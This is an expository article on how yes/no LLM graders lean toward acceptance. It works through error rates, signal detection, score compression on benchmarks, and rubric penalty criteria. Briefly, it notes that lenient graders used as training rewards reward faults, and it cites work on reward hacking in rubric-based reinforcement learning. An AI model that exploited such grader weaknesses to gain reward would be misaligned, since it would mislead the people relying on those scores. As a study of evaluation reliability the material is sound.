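# Leniency and yes-saying in language models that grade by yes or no

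## What a yes/no grader does and the two ways it can lean

A grader is a language model that answers yes or no when asked whether a piece of work meets a criterion, meaning one checkable statement about that work. Papers also call it a judge, verifier or validator. Graders are popular because human checking is slow. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) needed roughly 200 person-hours to label the feedback that five models wrote on 366 faulty student programs. But many graders are more likely to accept work that fails the criterion than to reject work that meets it.

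### One grading call

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condensed example based on a real case. A coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal the secret keys in a certain file and never to mention that rule to the user. A user who is debugging a deployment asks the assistant to open the file and paste a payment key. The assistant refuses, explaining that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets.

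The grader receives this exchange and one criterion: does the assistant avoid quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions in messages that the user can see? The grader answers yes because the assistant refused to reveal secrets. That reason is true but irrelevant to the criterion. The right answer is no because, although the assistant was right to refuse, its explanation revealed the rule it had been told to keep secret.

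Evaluators usually write a list of criteria for a task, collect a yes/no verdict on each, and add up the verdicts. For example, a research report graded on ten criteria worth one point each scores 8 out of 10 if the grader answers yes to eight. Some schemes give the criteria different weights, and some subtract points for faults. In a simpler scheme, the grader judges each answer as a whole to be valid or invalid, and the score of the model being tested is the share of its answers judged valid.

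Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, now rely heavily on sums of these yes/no verdicts. Peng and colleagues work with two kinds of material that benchmarks grade this way: research reports that average about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and logs of coding sessions that average 49,400. The same verdict can also serve as a signal for monitoring a running system, a filter that decides which examples enter a training set, or a reward in reinforcement learning, where training shifts a model towards whatever behaviour earns reward. A wrong yes inflates a benchmark score, and in training it rewards the model for a fault.

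### The verdict table

Suppose a grader checks ten responses against ten criteria each, and suppose that careful people have already settled the right answer in all 100 cases. The responses truly meet the criterion in 80 cases and truly fail it in 20. The grader's verdicts might fall out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Grader answers yes | Grader answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion truly met | 76 | 4 | 80 |
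| Criterion truly not met | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The grader made 12 false acceptances, answering yes when the truth was no, and 4 false rejections, answering no when the truth was yes. The base rate, which is the share of cases in which the criterion is truly met, is 80% here.

Two rates describe the grader itself. The true positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of truly met cases that the grader calls met. Here it is 76 of 80, or 95%. The true negative rate (TNR), also called specificity, is the share of truly unmet cases that the grader calls unmet. Here it is 8 of 20, or 40%. The grader therefore wrongly rejects 5% of the met cases and wrongly accepts 60% of the unmet ones.

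Plain accuracy hides the gap. The grader is right in 84 cases out of 100, but a program that always printed "yes" would be right in 80. The problem gets worse as bad work gets rarer. About 7.5% of the feedback items that Jain and colleagues labelled were invalid. On such material, a grader with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, roughly the pattern they report for most of their models, would be about 91% accurate, while a program that always printed "valid" would be 92.5% accurate.

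Raw error counts also mislead. If the grader in the table judged 100 new cases with a base rate of 95% and its two rates stayed the same, it would make about five false rejections and three false acceptances. It would look strict by count, but only because there were fewer bad cases for it to accept wrongly. To tell whether a grader leans, we therefore need both of its rates.

Below, discrimination means TPR + TNR − 1, which measures how well a grader separates met from unmet cases. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that tosses a coin or always gives the same answer. The grader in the table scores 0.95 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.35. Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, which converts to discrimination by doubling it and subtracting 1. Neither figure shows whether a grader leans toward yes or no. A harsh grader with a TPR of 40% and a TNR of 95% would also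 score 0.35.

*Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of models that mark exam-style answers, offers a way to pull ability and direction apart. It treats the grader as a mixture. With probability c the grader applies the criterion and gets the case right. With probability 1 − c it does not apply the criterion, and then it answers "correct" with some fixed probability p, whatever the truth. The two rates follow:

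TPR = c + (1 − c) × p

TNR = c + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

Adding the lines gives TPR + TNR = 1 + c, so c equals the discrimination defined above. Solving for p gives the false acceptance rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. For the grader in the table, that is 0.60 / 0.65, or about 0.92. Its verdicts look like those of someone who applies the criterion about a third of the time and otherwise marks "met" in nine cases out of ten.

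The words "look like" are needed in that sentence because the model assumes that the grader is equally likely to apply the criterion properly to good and bad work, which may well be false. Confirming that a coding log contains a required test can take one glance at the right line, but confirming that the test is absent requires reading the entire log. A grader that overlooks things would then have a low TNR even if it had no general tendency to approve, and the formula would still return a high p. So p summarises a pattern in the verdicts but doesn't show what caused it.

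The "truth" in such a table also comes from people, who sometimes disagree. Peng and colleagues had two groups label their 2,458 cases independently. The groups agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. Such disagreement may explain why a grader's rates fall a few points short of perfect, but it can't explain a TNR as low as 25%.

### Leniency and yes-saying

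The grader in the table leans towards "yes", and on those criteria "yes" favours the response. Either of two tendencies would produce that table. Leniency is a lean towards verdicts that favour the response, whether the favourable answer is "yes" or "no". Yes-saying, which psychologists call acquiescence, is a lean towards answering "yes", even when that counts against the response.

Suppose a model grades a summary of a medical trial against the criterion "The summary gives the number of participants." The summary mentions only "a large group of patients", so the right answer is no. A lenient grader tends to answer yes because that lets the summary pass, while a yes-saying grader tends to answer yes because it favours the word itself. Nobody could tell the two apart from this verdict, or from any number of verdicts on criteria where yes means a pass.

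The criterion could instead describe a fault, such as "The summary contains a figure that does not appear in the trial report". If the summary does contain an invented figure, the lenient grader tends to answer no and miss the fault, while the yes-saying grader answers yes and happens to be right. If the summary is clean, the lenient grader correctly answers no, while the yes-saying grader reports a fault that does not exist. Criteria of this sort often carry negative points, so the difference between the graders can change the score a lot.

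TPR and TNR are defined by the verdict "met", regardless of whom that verdict benefits, so leniency can lower either rate. On an ordinary criterion, it lowers the TNR. On a criterion that describes a fault, "met" means that the fault is present, so leniency lowers the TPR. Yes-saying lowers the TNR on both kinds of criteria. A grader can have both habits, which then reinforce each other on ordinary criteria and partly cancel on fault criteria.

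*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a yes/no question combines the judgment, the answer word and the printed position of the option in a single token, since "yes" is usually printed first. An apparent preference for "yes" could therefore be a preference for whichever option comes first. Models can also favour "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found this on English legal texts, mostly even where "no" signalled agreement.

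### The same two habits in people

Both ideas are much older than language models, and survey researchers worked out the first. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, defines acquiescence as "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content". The neatest evidence comes from asking people whether they agree with a statement and whether they agree with its reversal. Averaged over seven studies, 22% of respondents agreed with both, and only 10% disagreed with both. In another set of eight studies, on average 14% more people endorsed a view when asked to agree or disagree with it than when asked to choose between it and another view. Krosnick puts the typical effect at about 10%, and reports comparable evidence for yes/no questions.

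He found that people answer factual yes/no questions correctly more often when the correct answer is yes, and this finding applies directly to grading. In the terms of the verdict table, people have a higher TPR than TNR.

The reasons people do this are less clear. Psychologists have mostly pointed to personality, since some people are generally agreeable and presumably answer questionnaires the same way. Sociologists have pointed to deference towards an interviewer of higher standing. Krosnick adds a third explanation, satisficing, in which people settle for an answer that is good enough. A respondent looks first for reasons to agree and tires before looking for reasons to disagree, or in the extreme case agrees out of politeness without weighing the statement. Personality can't fully explain the tendency, because a person's acquiescence on one set of yes/no questions correlates only 0.16,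 on average, with their acquiescence on another.

The term "leniency" comes from research on how supervisors and teachers rate other people. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, trace it to Kneeland, who used it in 1929 for raters who "rate well above the midpoint of the scales used". Two years later, Ford introduced "severe" for the opposite habit. Textbooks still use both terms. For example, the glossary of McGraw Hill's *Psychological Testing and Assessment* contrasts leniency error, also called generosity error, with severity error.

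Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from the late 1970s and found that researchers disagreed about what leniency was. Some defined it as ratings higher than the person's true performance deserved, and others as an average rating above the midpoint of the scale. Comparison with the midpoint was by far the most common way to measure it. Saal and colleagues object that this comparison assumes average performance falls at the midpoint, even though employers select and train staff to perform above it.

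A grader that answers yes nine times in ten may be lenient, or most of the work may be good. On the programming feedback that Jain and colleagues labelled, a flawless grader would have answered "valid" more than 92% of the time. Showing that a grader is lenient requires comparing its answers with the correct ones, so the definition uses TPR and TNR rather than the share of yeses.

### What papers call it

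Research on graders has no settled vocabulary, and the terms in use overlap but differ slightly in meaning. *Judging the Judges* uses "leniency bias" for the default towards "correct" that p captures. Jain and colleagues use "positive bias" and "agreeableness bias", and define agreeableness as a high TPR together with a low TNR. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which studies models that judge how relevant a document is to a search, uses "overrating" for giving a higher label than a human did. That term also covers scales with more than two steps.

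"Over-crediting" is a narrower term. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses it for the rate at which a grader scores an AI agent's failed runs as successes, which is 1 − TNR. A grader can over-credit without leaning either way if it wrongly fails good runs just as often. The paper's proposed grader wrongly passed 6 of 62 test runs and wrongly failed 8.

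Leniency here means a grader's lean in favour of the response, whatever a given paper calls it. It describes a grader on a particular kind of task, and the same model may not be lenient on others. Peng and colleagues found GPT-5.4 strict on coding logs and more permissive on research reports. Yes-saying means acquiescence in Krosnick's narrow sense.

The term "agreeableness" needs more care because it names a disposition, both in ordinary English and in personality psychology, so calling a grader agreeable already offers an explanation for its verdicts. Here it means the general readiness to agree, approve and please that a model may acquire when developers tune it to satisfy its users. That readiness may make graders lenient, just as an agreeable character may make some survey respondents say yes. But a grader that simply missed faults would also have a high TPR and a low TNR.

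## How false acceptances raise scores and hide differences

A grader's TPR and TNR determine the average score it gives to work of a given quality. Suppose a grader with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, roughly the pattern in Jain and colleagues' results, judges 1,000 answers, of which 500 are correct. It accepts 480 of the correct answers and 375 of the incorrect ones, or 855 in total, so a model that is right half the time scores 85.5%.

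### The measured pass rate

Call the true pass rate g and the measured pass rate m. On average,

m = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

The first term is the good answers that the grader accepts, and the second is the bad answers that it accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces this arithmetic to Rogan and Gladen, who in 1978 worked out how to estimate the prevalence of a condition from a test with known error rates.

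For the example grader, the formula reduces to m = 0.75 + 0.21g. A model that never produced a correct answer would still score 75%, and a flawless one would score 96%, so all models fall within a 21-point range. A model with a true score of 20% scores 79.2% under this grader, one with a true 50% scores 85.5%, and one with a true 92.5% scores 94.4%. The grader adds 59 points to the first model's score but only 2 to the last model's, so weak models gain most from a lenient grader.

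Above a certain point the same grader starts to understate scores. The bias is m − g = 0.75 − 0.79g, which is zero when g is 0.75 / 0.79, or 94.9%. In general the bias changes sign at

g = (1 − TNR) / [(1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR)]

Suppose 980 of 1,000 answers are correct. The grader rejects 4% of correct answers, or about 39. It accepts 15 incorrect ones, because there are only 20. The measured score is therefore 95.6%, more than two points too low. Lee and colleagues illustrate the effect with a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. Its bias changes sign at a true score of 75%, so it would understate the scores of many good models.

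This crossing point has the same formula as p in the mixture model from *Judging the Judges*. The two match because a grader that applies the criterion 21% of the time, and otherwise says yes 94.9% of the time, reports a weighted average of the true pass rate and 94.9%. This averaging pulls every score towards 94.9%, which raises scores for nearly all models and lowers them for the very best.

### Differences shrink

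People usually run benchmarks to compare models, and an evaluator might hope that a uniform inflation would cancel out. It doesn't, because the inflation isn't uniform. Subtracting the formula for one model from the formula for another gives

difference in m = (TPR + TNR − 1) × difference in g

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives this result and identifies the multiplier as Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing. It is the same quantity we defined earlier as discrimination. For the example grader it is 0.21, so a true gain of 10 points shows up as 2.1 points.

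Sampling noise can easily hide a gap that small. Suppose one model is right 50% of the time and another 60%, and an evaluator wants the gap between them to be twice its standard error. With perfect labels and separate sets of questions, about 200 answers from each model are enough. With the example grader, which scores the two models at 85.5% and 87.6%, the evaluator needs about 2,100 from each. Correcting the scores afterwards doesn't recover the lost information. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of a corrected score divides by the square of the grader's discrimination, TPR + TNR − 1, so halving the discrimination roughly quadruples the variance.

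Shrinkage alone preserves the ranking of the models, at least on average, if the multiplier is positive and the grader has the same two rates for every model. Collot and colleagues list the assumption of equal rates among their limitations, noting that graders may favour output from their own model family. A model might also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Strong compression of the scores makes small inconsistencies in the grader look like large differences in ability. Suppose two models are both right half the time, and the grader's TNR is 25% on the first model's answers but 15% on the second's. The second model then scores 90.5% and the first 85.5%. With constant rates, it would take a true difference of about 24 points to produce that 5-point gap.

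Comparing scores from different graders is even riskier. If a model's true pass rate is 50%, Lee and colleagues' example grader would give it a score of 60%, while the lenient grader would give it 85%. Lee and colleagues warn that some advances reported in the literature may come from such differences in evaluation.

### Why agreement with humans looks reassuring

Developers often validate a grader by checking how often its verdicts match human labels. The expected share of matches is g × TPR + (1 − g) × TNR, which depends on g as much as on the grader. The table shows the example grader on four sets of answers, holding its two rates fixed and assuming the human labels are right.

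| True pass rate | Measured pass rate | Agreement with humans | Agreement if every verdict were yes | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79.2% | 39.2% | 20.0% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 85.5% | 60.5% | 50.0% | 0.21 |
| 92.5% | 94.4% | 90.7% | 92.5% | 0.24 |
| 98% | 95.6% | 94.6% | 98.0% | 0.13 |

A developer who validated this grader on mostly good answers would report agreement with humans above 90%, but would reject the grader after validating it on mostly bad answers. Once the true pass rate exceeds about 86%, a program that always prints "yes" agrees with humans more often than the grader does.

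The worse of two graders can also have the higher agreement. In a safety-testing example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of 1,000 responses violated a policy. One grader caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the harmless responses. The other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second grader has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most of the responses were harmless. The first has the higher discrimination, 0.61 to 0.49, so it would preserve more of any real difference between two models.

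Cohen's kappa, in the last column of the table, is the usual remedy. It measures agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance if each kept its own overall rate of yeses. A grader that always says yes gets a kappa of zero, and the example grader's low values do indicate a problem. But its kappa ranges from 0.10 to 0.24 even though the grader itself never changes, so kappas from sets with different base rates aren't comparable. Balanced accuracy, by contrast, is 60.5% in every row.

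Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for that reason, and they tested the advice in 100,000 simulated contests between three graders. The grader with the best balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked five models most accurately in 75% of contests, against 67.5% for the grader with the best plain accuracy. The simulation drew error rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so many of its graders were worse than a coin toss, and the margin may differ among realistic graders. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) takes the same approach for a model that looks for outdated clauses in documents. Its main measure is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that flags every answer catches every fault without telling faulty answers from sound ones.

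### Ability and threshold

Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a grader would do better if it were stricter. Signal detection theory offers a way to work that out. It assumes that each case has a number measuring the evidence that the criterion is met, and that the grader answers yes whenever this number exceeds a threshold. Cases that meet the criterion produce higher numbers on average than cases that don't, but the two sets of numbers form overlapping bell curves, so any threshold leads to some errors.

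Two quantities describe such a grader. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines them, d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the two curves in units of their spread, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. (The theory calls c the "criterion", a different sense from the one used here.) With z as the function that turns a rate into a distance along a standard bell curve, the example grader has

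d′ = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR) = 1.75 − 0.67 = 1.08

c = −½ × [z(TPR) + z(1 − TNR)] = −½ × (1.75 + 0.67) = −1.21

A negative c means the grader leans towards yes, and −1.21 is a strong lean. The threshold is below the centre of even the unmet curve, so three quarters of the failing work passes.

Now move the threshold and leave the curves alone. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies the theory to refusals of unsafe requests, gives the equation for the resulting trade-off. With d′ fixed at 1.08, it produces these rates:

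| Threshold | TPR | TNR | TPR + TNR − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, as in the example | 96% | 25% | 0.21 |
| Neutral | 70.5% | 70.5% | 0.41 |
| Strict | 42% | 90% | 0.32 |

A stricter threshold helps up to a point. At the neutral threshold, discrimination (TPR + TNR − 1) nearly doubles, and a true gain of 10 points shows up as 4 points instead of 2. But the grader now rejects about 30% of good work. A model with a true pass rate of 92.5% would score about 67%, an error of 25 points, compared with 2 at the lenient threshold. An even stricter threshold catches more bad work but rejects more than half of the good work. No threshold makes this grader highly accurate on both good and bad work. Reaching 96% on both would take a d′ of about 3.5, which requires a grader that is better at telling good work from bad.

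Of Jain and colleagues' 14 graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, 53.5%, and the lowest TPR, 83.8%. Those rates give a d′ of 1.07, almost the same as the lenient example's, which suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better at telling valid feedback from invalid and only had a stricter threshold for saying yes. Its TPR + TNR − 1 is still higher, at 0.37. But on feedback that is 92.5% valid, it would agree with humans only about 82% of the time, so a developer who chose by agreement would prefer the more lenient grader.

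The mixture model gives a different explanation of the same numbers. In that model, a grader that answers yes less often when it isn't applying the criterion loses exactly as much TPR as it gains in TNR, so its discrimination doesn't improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore have applied the criterion more often than the other graders did. One pair of rates per grader isn't enough to tell which explanation is right; that would require testing the same grader at several thresholds.

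Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three models to check 929 correct and 929 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, using five wordings of the instruction. In some runs, the context already included an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, the repair exchange cut false rejections by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. Compared with no earlier exchange, it moved the threshold towards acceptance in all 15, but produced no statistically reliable change in d′, which measures how well a model separates correct from incorrect solutions. The test for d′ was only half as sensitive as the test for the threshold, so it could have missed a small improvement. The study also selected models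 whose verdicts were known to respond to framing, and one of the two models it excluded showed the opposite effect.

Leniency was an improvement there, and balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations. One of the three models, Ministral-3-14B, had initially reported errors in 69% of the correct solutions. The researchers checked 50 of those reports by hand and found that 41 were plainly wrong. A shift towards yes helps a grader that is too strict and harms one that is already too lenient, even if the grader's ability stays the same.

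Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, study a related trade-off between how often a verdict survives an edit that shouldn't matter and how often it changes after an edit that should. They argue that two graders at their default settings are arbitrary points on two different trade-off curves, and that the one that looks more sensitive may be worse at every matched setting. They therefore ask each grader for a score on a scale and apply the cut-off themselves, which they couldn't do with a bare yes or no.

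The neutral figure of about 70% assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found unequal widths when three small open models answered factual questions. The evidence was the probability each model assigned to its own answer, and it varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all 42 conditions. In the most unequal condition, the narrower curve had about half the spread of the wider one. If the example grader's curves were that unequal, its two rates would meet at about 82%. That figure is uncertain because the study tested question answering rather than grading. Still, a d′ calculated from a single pair of rates is only a rough guide, and a stricter threshold could help more than the table suggests. Even with both rates at 82%, the grader would erase more than a third of any true difference.

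### A ten-criterion rubric

The same errors affect scores that add up several verdicts. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and on every criterion the example grader has a 96% chance of accepting a response that meets it and a 75% chance of accepting one that doesn't. If a response meets six criteria, the grader credits an average of 6 × 0.96 = 5.76 of those and 4 × 0.75 = 3 of the four it fails, for a total of 8.76. A response that meets none averages 7.5 and a perfect one averages 9.6, so the full range from 0 to 10 shrinks to about two points near the top. Criteria with negative points need a separate calculation.

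These averages hold whether or not errors on different criteria are related. Calculating how often a particular response gets a particular score requires a further assumption. The simplest is independence, meaning that an error on one criterion makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. On that assumption, the response that meets six criteria would reach a pass mark of eight about 89% of the time. It would tie with or beat a perfect response in about 39% of comparisons.

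An all-or-nothing rule, under which a response passes only if the grader says yes to every criterion, lowers scores, but mostly by adding up false rejections. A response that meets all ten criteria passes with probability 0.96¹⁰, or 66%, so a third of perfect responses fail. A response with one failure passes with probability 0.96⁹ × 0.75, or 52%, and one with four failures still passes 25% of the time. The rule separates perfect responses from those with one failure by only about 14 points, where a reliable grader would separate them by 100. A benchmark with this rule could therefore understate a strong model's pass rate even though its grader is lenient on every criterion.

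Real errors are probably not independent. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu assembled the answers from prepared sentences, so the right verdict on every item was known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the grader marked 10.4% of the missing items as present and 0.1% of the present items as missing, which raised the average score by 0.46 points. The errors also clustered, with a variance in errors per answer of 0.72, compared with the 0.47 expected if they were independent. Three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors.

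Zhu's grader was far more accurate than the one in the example, and its task was easier than most because it was close to checking whether a known sentence was present. Still, the grader got 4.7% of single verdicts wrong, and with a pass mark of six items it made the wrong pass-or-fail decision 10% of the time.

The all-or-nothing figures change considerably when errors bunch within a response. In the extreme case, the grader is either accepting or not for a whole response, and its errors coincide as far as the two error rates allow. A perfect response would then pass 96% of the time instead of 66%, and a response with any failures would pass 75% of the time, whether it failed one criterion or all ten. Actual graders presumably fall between this extreme and independence, so average error rates are enough to predict the average score on a rubric but not how many faulty responses will get full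 marks.

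## Why missed faults weaken penalties

Many rubrics also include penalty criteria, which describe a fault and carry negative points. A "met" verdict on these criteria lowers the score, so leniency pushes the grader toward "not met" while yes-saying pushes it toward "met".

### The signed-weight score

The usual scoring formula comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, write it out for use as a training reward. With w for a criterion's points and v for the verdict (1 for met, 0 for not met),

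score = sum of w × v over all criteria ÷ sum of the positive w

A response that meets every positive criterion and commits none of the listed faults scores 1. Faults count only in the numerator, so a response gains nothing by avoiding them but loses points for each one it commits, and its score can fall below zero. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, and one weak model averaged −0.02% on the benchmark's hardest consultation questions.

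Worse faults usually carry larger penalties. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) asked lawyers and finance professionals to weight each criterion from −10 to 10. Irrelevant tangents get −1 to −3, significant errors −4 to −7, and faults that make the response invalid, harmful or unethical −8 to −10.

In one LexRubric case, someone received repeated transfers of money from a friend who had romantic feelings for them, with no agreement on interest or repayment. The friend has sued, calling the money a loan, and the recipient asks how to defend the case. The rubric sets a large penalty, 8 points, for an answer that treats the money as an agreed loan without questioning this or offering counterarguments. Suppose the positive criteria total 40 points (an invented figure) and an answer earns 24 of them but commits this fault. It should score (24 − 8) / 40, or 40%, but it scores 60%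 if the grader misses the fault.

Some training setups change the formula. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* clips the reward at zero, so once it reaches zero, further faults don't lower it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit the response for each fault it avoids and divide by the sum of the points' absolute values. For any one rubric, this only shifts and rescales the unclipped score, so it doesn't change how responses to the same question rank. The loan answer would get 24 / 48, or 50%, and a blank page would get 8 / 48 for avoiding the fault. Under both formulas, the grader still has to mark whether the fault is present.

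### What "met" means on a penalty criterion

The grader must answer "met" when the response contains the fault, although the word sounds like approval. A grader that reads "met" as "this response is fine" will penalise responses without the fault and fail to penalise those that have it.

Grader prompts therefore include worked examples. In one example from the prompt that Chen and colleagues print, a user has lost their job for no reason, and the assistant suggests collecting evidence and consulting labour arbitration or a lawyer. The criterion is "provides clearly wrong or misleading legal information", and the right verdict is false because the advice is sound. A second example pairs a concise response with a criterion about verbosity, and the right verdict is again false. The prompt also explains that a penalty criterion may mention what a good answer would do, but only to clarify the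 fault, and that the grader shouldn't judge by those features. It also states whether the current criterion is negative.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses similar examples, built on the question of whether smoking is good for you and the criterion "Is overly verbose". *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) avoids the awkward word by having the grader report whether a pitfall is present or not present. Software then reverses the verdict, so that 1 always favours the response.

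Even rare misreadings weaken a penalty. Suppose a grader never misjudges a response but reverses the meaning of "met" one time in ten. On a criterion worth −8, it deducts an average of 7.2 points from faulty responses and 0.8 from clean ones, so the difference between them falls from 8 to 6.4. Some of these errors would look like yes-saying. A grader that answers "met" to mean that a clean response is good penalises that response, so false penalties alone don't show a bias towards "yes".

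Instructions meant to make a grader strict can also make it lenient about faults. The LexRubric prompt calls for "false" whenever the response is too general or the match needs several steps of inference. This makes credit for merits harder to get, but it also makes penalties less likely, because "false" on a criterion that describes a fault means no penalty. The rule that every part of a criterion must hold has the same effect, since a response avoids the penalty if any part of the described fault is missing.

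A penalty criterion may not read like a complaint. Akyürek and colleagues give the example "The response discusses IRC Section 355", a provision of the US tax code that was irrelevant to the question. The wording doesn't show that "yes" counts against the response. A lenient grader that doesn't know the criterion's sign may have no reason to prefer "no", while a yes-saying grader would answer "yes" regardless. Stating the sign should prevent some misreadings, but it also reveals which answer would avoid the penalty. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

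### Three ways to word a requirement

A rubric writer could express the concern about the loan in at least three ways.

| Wording | Example criterion | Points if met | Effect of leniency | Effect of yes-saying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit present | The answer questions whether the parties agreed on a loan | +8 | False "yes", score too high | False "yes", score too high |
| Fault absent | The answer avoids assuming that the parties agreed on a loan | +8 | False "yes", score too high | False "yes", score too high |
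| Fault present | The answer assumes that the parties agreed on a loan | −8 | False "no", score too high | False "yes", score too low |

Only the third wording tells the two habits apart.

The second wording awards points for a "yes", though it is easy to mistake for a penalty criterion because it is about a fault. Peng and colleagues' criterion about hidden instructions has this form, since it asks whether the assistant avoids revealing them. The grader wrongly answered "yes" and so missed a fault, an error that either leniency or yes-saying would produce.

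Negated questions may also bias a grader toward yes. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that a question such as "Is it not probable that…?" can sound as if the questioner expects a yes. Braun likewise treated "don't you agree" as ambiguous. A writer who rewords a penalty as "Does the answer not assume a loan?" to remove one bias may therefore introduce another. "Avoids" is probably safer than "not", though neither work tested the two words in a grading prompt.

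Some models tend to answer no instead. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models giving negative answers more often when a yes/no question is used to test the same knowledge. A grader with this bias would miss faults under the third wording, as a lenient grader would, but it would be too harsh under the first two. A high rate of missed faults on penalty criteria could therefore come from either bias, and telling them apart requires checking the same grader on ordinary criteria.

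### Does a grader that leans towards yes weaken penalties?

People often assume that it does. Whether they are right depends on which habit the grader has and on what "weaken" means.

Take a penalty criterion worth −8 whose fault occurs in 30% of responses. A perfect grader charges each faulty response 8 points and each clean one nothing, for a mean penalty of 2.40. In general,

mean penalty = 8 × [fault rate × TPR + (1 − fault rate) × (1 − TNR)]

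TPR is the share of faults that the grader detects, and 1 − TNR is the share of clean responses on which it raises a false alarm. Suppose a lenient grader detects 60% of faults and raises false alarms on 5% of clean responses, while a yes-saying grader detects 95% and raises false alarms on 40%. (All these rates are invented.)

| Grader | Mean charge, faulty responses | Mean charge, clean responses | Mean penalty overall | Gap between faulty and clean |
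|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 8.00 | 0.00 | 2.40 | 8.00 |
| Lenient | 4.80 | 0.40 | 1.72 | 4.40 |
| Yes-saying | 7.60 | 3.20 | 4.52 | 4.40 |

The lenient grader applies about 28% too little in penalties. The yes-saying grader applies nearly twice the correct amount, so the common claim is false for that grader if "weaken" means "penalize less".

But a penalty is also supposed to make a faulty response score lower than a clean one, and both graders shrink that gap equally, from 8 points to an average of 4.4. The average gap equals the size of the penalty multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.55 for each grader. If two responses differ only in this fault, and the grader's errors on them are independent, either grader ranks the clean one higher 57% of the time, ties them 41% of the time and ranks the faulty one higher 2% of the time. Most ties happen because the lenient grader penalizes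 neither response or the yes-saying grader penalizes both.

The average penalty is a poor measure of a grader's leniency. At the lenient grader's error rates, false alarms outnumber missed faults when fewer than about 11% of responses contain the fault. At 5%, the correct mean penalty is 0.40, but the lenient grader's is 0.62. Severe faults are presumably rare in the output of strong models, so a lenient grader could easily penalize those models too heavily on average while still missing four in ten of their severe faults.

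Suppose we reword the criterion to "fault absent", worth +8, and assume that each grader's habit stays equally strong. Both graders then award the points to 95% of clean responses and 40% of faulty ones. The mean award is 6.28, where 5.60 is correct. The rewording has replaced the yes-saying grader's false penalties with inflated scores. Neither grader has become better at telling faulty responses from clean ones, and the gap between their mean awards is still 4.4 points. The two graders are also now indistinguishable, which is why experiments on the word "yes" reverse the question and compare the answers.

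### Missing error rates for penalty criteria

Measured rates could replace the invented ones above if researchers reported TPR and TNR separately for positive and negative criteria. No one appears to have published this split for HealthBench, PRBench, LexRubric or ResearchRubrics. The agreement figures for these benchmarks either split the criteria in other ways or don't split them at all.

Chen and colleagues had three legal experts grade six models' answers to 50 legal questions. The team's automated grader agreed with the experts on 79.36% of criteria, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.589. Akyürek and colleagues compared three graders with experts on 101 tasks and found average kappas from 0.535 to 0.605. The kappa between the experts was 0.589. Both teams report these results for all criteria together.

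*ResearchRubrics* (2025), which covers research reports written by AI agents, groups disagreements between the grader and humans by the category and importance of the criteria. They disagreed on a smaller share of mandatory criteria than optional ones. *RubricEval* (2026) reports accuracy by type of requirement, and one of its graders, GPT-4o, was right on only 61.3% of criteria about ordering. Neither breakdown shows whether graders miss faults more often than they wrongly credit merits.

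Mahmoud and colleagues found that 19.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on science answers were false acceptances and 4.4% were false rejections, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. But every criterion in their data had positive points, so the figures can't show how the same grader would handle penalties.

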